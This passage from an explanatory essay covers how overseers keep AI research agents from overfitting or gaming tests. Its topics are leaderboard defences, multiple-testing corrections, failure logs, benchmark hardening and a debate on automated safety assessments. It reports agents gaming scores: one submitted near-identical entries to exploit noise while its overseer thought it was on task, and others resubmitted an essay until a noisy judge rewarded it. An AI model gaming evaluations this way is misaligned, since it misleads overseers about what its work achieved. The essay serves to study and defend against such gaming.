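The method assumes that most models don't overfit. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that the number of bad ideas it can handle grows only with the square of the number of hidden examples, so a search that keeps producing overfitted models will eventually exceed that limit.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a simpler method for machine-learning competitions, in which entrants repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The Ladder publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by more than a set step, and rounds it to the nearest step. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a step of one point and a best score of 80, a submission that scores 80.6 is shown as 80, and one that scores 81.4 is shown as 81. The published score can then rise only about 100 times, however many submissions the entrant makes, which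 limits how much anyone can learn about the hidden answers.

Suppose a test has 4,000 hidden yes-or-no answers. An entrant submits 1,000 sets of random guesses, keeps the sets that score above 50 percent, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. The combined answers will score about 61 percent on an ordinary leaderboard but 50 percent on new questions, because the entrant knows nothing about the subject. Blum and Hardt tried this attack on a test of that size. Even when they adapted it to the Ladder, the Ladder's error was no larger than the luckiest single set of guesses would produce, which is about 2.6 percentage points for 1,000 sets.

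When replayed on 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition, the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as the original leaderboard. That competition had little overfitting, so the replay shows that the Ladder does no harm, while the evidence that it protects against overfitting comes from the attack.

The Ladder also makes it harder to infer answers one at a time, as Anthropic's agents did. Changing one answer in 4,000 moves the score by 0.025 points, which is rarely enough to reach the next step. Limiting what each submission reveals may therefore work better than limiting the number of submissions. In Anthropic's April study, limiting the number helped only when the limit was extremely strict.

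However, the Ladder assumes one searcher per account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the test data needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A hundred agents that share their findings but have separate ladders would need about a hundred times as much data as one agent, so whoever runs them should put them all on a single ladder.

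Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested whether Claude agents do worse research when they see less of their scores. On eight machine-learning datasets, some agents saw a full score after each submission, and others learned only whether they had beaten their previous best. The second group did as well or slightly better on held-out data for every dataset. With only three runs per condition, the experiment could have missed a small drop in performance, but a large one is unlikely. Useful changes probably had effects big enough that the exact score added little useful information.

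### Correcting for the number of trials

*The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) explains the problem with a popular cartoon in which scientists test jelly beans for a link with acne, one color at a time. If there is no real link, testing 20 colors at a 5 percent significance threshold gives a 64 percent chance that at least one color passes.

The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. If an agent tests 10,000 useless ideas at the 5 percent level, about 500 will pass by luck. Dividing 0.05 by 10,000 lowers the threshold to 0.000005, which keeps the chance that any useless idea passes to at most 5 percent. The number of measurements needed per test grows slowly with the number of ideas. To keep an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, each test needs about 4.5 times as many measurements as an uncorrected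 test for 10,000 ideas, and about six times as many for a million.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares several rules for accepting changes in a long automated search. A language model proposed up to eight changes to a classification program in each of 200 rounds, and the researchers scored every change on the same 2,000 examples. They called an accepted change false if it did not improve the program's performance on held-out data.

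| Rule | False changes accepted in 30 runs | True improvement (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the top scorer if it beats the current version | 75 | 7.04 |
| Bonferroni, with a threshold of 0.05/(200 × 8) | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE, the researchers' own method | 0 | 7.02 |

Nearly a fifth of the changes accepted under the first rule were not real improvements. The Bonferroni correction prevented this but also rejected most of the real improvements. With 10,000 examples instead of 2,000, it nearly matched the first rule, reaching 6.90 points against 7.19.

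Bonferroni also assumes that nobody used the test data to come up with the candidates, but in a long search each round's proposals depend on earlier results from the same data. REUSE (Risk-controlled Evaluation Under Sequential Evolution) limits this dependence by telling the proposer only which change, if any, it accepted in each round. The test data can then affect the proposals only through the record of those decisions, and the possible records can be counted. For example, there are 583,680 ways to accept three changes in 20 rounds of eight candidates each. REUSE divides its allowance for error among all possible records, so the guarantee holds whichever one occurs.

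On this task, though, Bonferroni made no false acceptances either, so the experiment doesn't show that the extra rigor was needed. The changes the first rule wrongly accepted also did no lasting damage, since it ended up with as good a program as REUSE did. False acceptances would matter more if each change carried its own risk, or if someone had to certify that the system had improved at every step.

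### Testing the finalists again

An overseer can often use fewer measurements by letting the search run without correction and then retesting the top candidates. An overseer who retests 20 finalists needs to correct for only 20 tests, which gives a threshold of 0.0025. Each retest needs about twice as many measurements as an uncorrected test, but on 20 ideas instead of 10,000. Only the new measurements should count, because averaging in the old scores would bring back some of the luck that got the finalists selected. When Gideoni and colleagues rescored their winning agent scaffolds, much of the apparent gain disappeared.

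Retesting works only if the best idea is among the finalists and the errors in the new measurements are independent of the old errors. It doesn't protect against gaming, as the bakery's paste showed.

### Recording the failures

An overseer can't correct for the number of trials without knowing it. Suppose a developer reports a result with a p-value of 0.001. If the developer was testing something that doesn't work, 200 attempts had an 18 percent chance of producing at least one result that good, and 10,000 attempts were almost certain to produce one. The report looks the same in both cases, so the overseer needs a complete log of the failures, preferably one that the computing system writes automatically and the developer can't edit.

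Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard for language models. Users type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few large companies test many versions of their models privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

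To test how much choosing the best of several submissions could matter, researchers submitted two identical copies of one model to a leaderboard. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four models from other developers ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If that is a 95 percent margin, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average. The researchers also submitted two different versions of another model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

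Testing 27 versions and releasing the best is sensible product development. The bias comes from publishing the score used to choose that version, and collecting new votes on it would remove the bias. Singh and colleagues instead recommend that the site publish every score permanently and limit each company to about three private versions at a time. Several of them work for Cohere, a smaller developer that competes on the leaderboard, so they have an interest in the outcome. They disclose this, and anyone can repeat the experiment with identical copies.

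Private testing also gave developers more of the users' questions, which they could train on. In a controlled experiment, adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate on a similar benchmark from 23.5 to 49.9 percent but had limited benefit on other tasks. Overseers couldn't detect this from a log of scores, so they also need to know how the searcher used the test material.

### Reading the methods

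Several of the tricks in Anthropic's April study, such as ignoring the teacher, got excellent scores but were obvious to anyone who read how the method worked. Reading methods is therefore one of the few checks whose errors differ from those of a numerical test, but it is slow. At two hours each, the 293 results that passed the first check would take one person about 15 weeks, and the 94 that passed two independent checks would take about five.

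Bertran and colleagues automated part of this. One agent compressed a method into a very short description and gave it to a fresh agent, which had the training data but had never seen the test or the original code. Good methods usually still worked when the fresh agent followed the description. With descriptions of 32 tokens, it came close to the original result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases.

Then the researchers gave agents direct access to the test data and told them to maximize the score by any means. Of the 102 models saved along the way, 38 had clearly overfitted. The fresh agents, working from descriptions of up to 128 tokens, failed to reproduce any of those 38 scores, and they also failed on 6 of the other 64. A description that short can convey a good idea but can't contain thousands of memorized answers.

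Compression exposes results that depend on the particular test examples, but it misses shortcuts that work on the whole dataset. For example, the instruction to choose the most common answer and ignore the teacher takes about a dozen words, and its result would reproduce perfectly. So a person still has to read the description and ask whether the method does what it was meant to do.

Long runs are hard to study even with complete logs. In 2026, one alignment team examined its own runs, in which four to six Claude agents worked for about 16 hours and submitted a couple of hundred findings. The agents' descriptions of their work became harder to understand as each run went on. To find out what the agents were doing, the team copied an agent's conversation partway through and asked the copy about its goals.

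In one run, the researcher in charge thought every agent had stayed on task, but questioning a copy revealed that one agent had submitted more than ten near-identical entries to exploit noise in the score. In another run, which the researcher had dismissed, the same method revealed stretches of real work. People tend to search a long log for what they already expect to find. But questioning a copy depends on the model answering honestly, and the question itself may prompt an answer that makes the agent's behavior look better than it was, so the agents' submissions are stronger evidence.

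In that team's most successful run, the agents reached the maximum score almost immediately. Since they could not raise it further, they built harder tests of their own and used those to improve their method. A second run went much the same way. But in a third task, scored by a noisy AI judge, the agents mostly resubmitted the same essay until it happened to score well, so the first two runs are not enough to conclude that agents do better without a score.

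### Searching for flaws before relying on a test

Before anyone relies on a test, overseers can run thousands of agents of their own whose only job is to pass it without doing the task, and then fix the flaws those agents exploit.

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) automates the process by having one agent attack the verifier and another repair it. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) also checks that a legitimate solution can still pass after each repair, because otherwise the easiest repair would be a test that rejects everything.

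*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports 324 confirmed exploits in one collection of programming tasks used for training, and working repairs for 290 of them. Each repair is a new test that the reference solution passes and the exploit fails. In two tasks, the original tests checked only unrelated work, so an agent could ignore the assignment and still get full marks. The paper treats its counts as lower bounds because a better attacker might find more exploits.

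Whether this favors the overseer depends largely on who searches harder. Suppose each attempt has the same chance g of finding a particular flaw. The flaw does damage only if the overseer misses it in m attempts and the later search finds it in n attempts, which has probability

(1 − g)^m × [1 − (1 − g)^n]

The danger is greatest for flaws of intermediate frequency, because very common flaws get repaired and very rare ones never come up. The table lists the highest value this probability can take for any g.

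| Overseer's attempts | Later search's attempts | Highest chance that a flaw does damage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 25% |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 3.5% |

A quick inspection by a few people offers little protection against a large search, and even matching the search's effort leaves a substantial risk from each flaw. But the overseer has some advantages that the formula leaves out. An agent told to cheat will probably find flaws more often than one trying to do the task, and the overseer can show it the test's code. If this makes each attempt ten times as productive, 10,000 attempts are as effective as 100,000 ordinary ones. Each repair also protects every later search that uses the test.

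The searcher also has advantages. The later search may use a stronger model, which can find flaws that the overseer's agents couldn't, and it may get feedback from the repaired test. A narrow repair blocks one exploit but leaves similar ones open, and each new test adds code that may have its own flaws. More demanding tests can also make gaming worse, as may have happened on SpecBench's compiler task. Searching for flaws in advance therefore works best when the overseer can recognize an exploit with certainty, repair its general cause and repeat the search whenever a stronger model becomes available. Programming tasks often meet these conditions, but an overseer can't recognize an exploit with certainty in a written argument that an AI system is safe.

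### Misleading safety assessments without deceit

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at AISI, is about such arguments. Many people hope to use AI agents for the research that establishes whether the next, more capable generation of AI is safe. The paper argues that these agents could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment even if they are honest and don't sabotage the work in secret pursuit of their own goals.

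The argument starts from two judgments that no experiment can settle. The first is how much the available tests reveal about the real system's safety. Researchers can't give a possibly dangerous system the chance to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does, so they study substitutes such as honesty tests and deliberately flawed small models. The second is how to combine many pieces of evidence that may share the same mistake.

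A simple calculation shows how much a shared assumption can matter. Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and ten independent studies of it all have reassuring results. If a safe system always produces such a result and an unsafe one does so a third of the time, the chance that the system is unsafe falls to about 1 in 59,000. Now suppose instead that all ten studies rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. The theory has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong, every study will be reassuring even if the system is unsafe. The chance that the system is unsafe is then about 9 percent, and a thousand more studies of the same kind would barely lower it.

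Human research has these problems too, but the AISI researchers expect them to be worse with AI agents, partly because training for human approval hides mistakes from reviewers. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make and no reviewer thinks to look for. In one of their examples, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. Copies of one model share blind spots, and they produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry. Agents may eventually design the safety metrics that other agents optimize, so one unnoticed flaw in a metric could affect all the work that relies on it.

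In most fields, later work exposes such errors. Physicists believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon it, and the delay hurt nobody. If an assessment of a very powerful AI system is mistaken, there may not be time to correct it.

The best empirical reply to the AISI argument is Anthropic's August study by Chen and colleagues, in which the agents' improvements held up in independent checks. But the paper's title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, meaning those that researchers can already measure. The AISI argument concerns the failures they can't measure, so the study leaves that part of the problem unsolved.

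Bertran and colleagues found that agents overfitted to a reused test much less than theory would allow. This is more reassuring about noise in a fixed dataset than about human reviewers, whose mistakes are systematic. An agent can learn a general style that reviewers find convincing, and that style will work on new reviewers too.

A third reply is that AI research is easier to audit than human research. An overseer can restart an agent from the same point, hide information from it, or have a different model attempt the same question, and can repeat these checks hundreds of times. Nobody can do that with a human research group. I think this is the strongest reason to doubt that automated research must be less trustworthy than human research, and the AISI researchers offer little direct evidence that it is. Their point about combining evidence is harder to answer, because different models can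 share training data and the same mistaken theory.

They suggest several ways to make progress. One is to have agents distill a large body of research into a few new studies from which another agent can predict the conclusions of the whole body. People could then read those few studies carefully, although they would have to trust the selection. Another is to have one team hide errors in research papers and a second team, with AI assistance, try to find them. That would replace the 2 percent assumed in the review arithmetic with a measured error rate, at least for the kinds of error the first team thought to plant.
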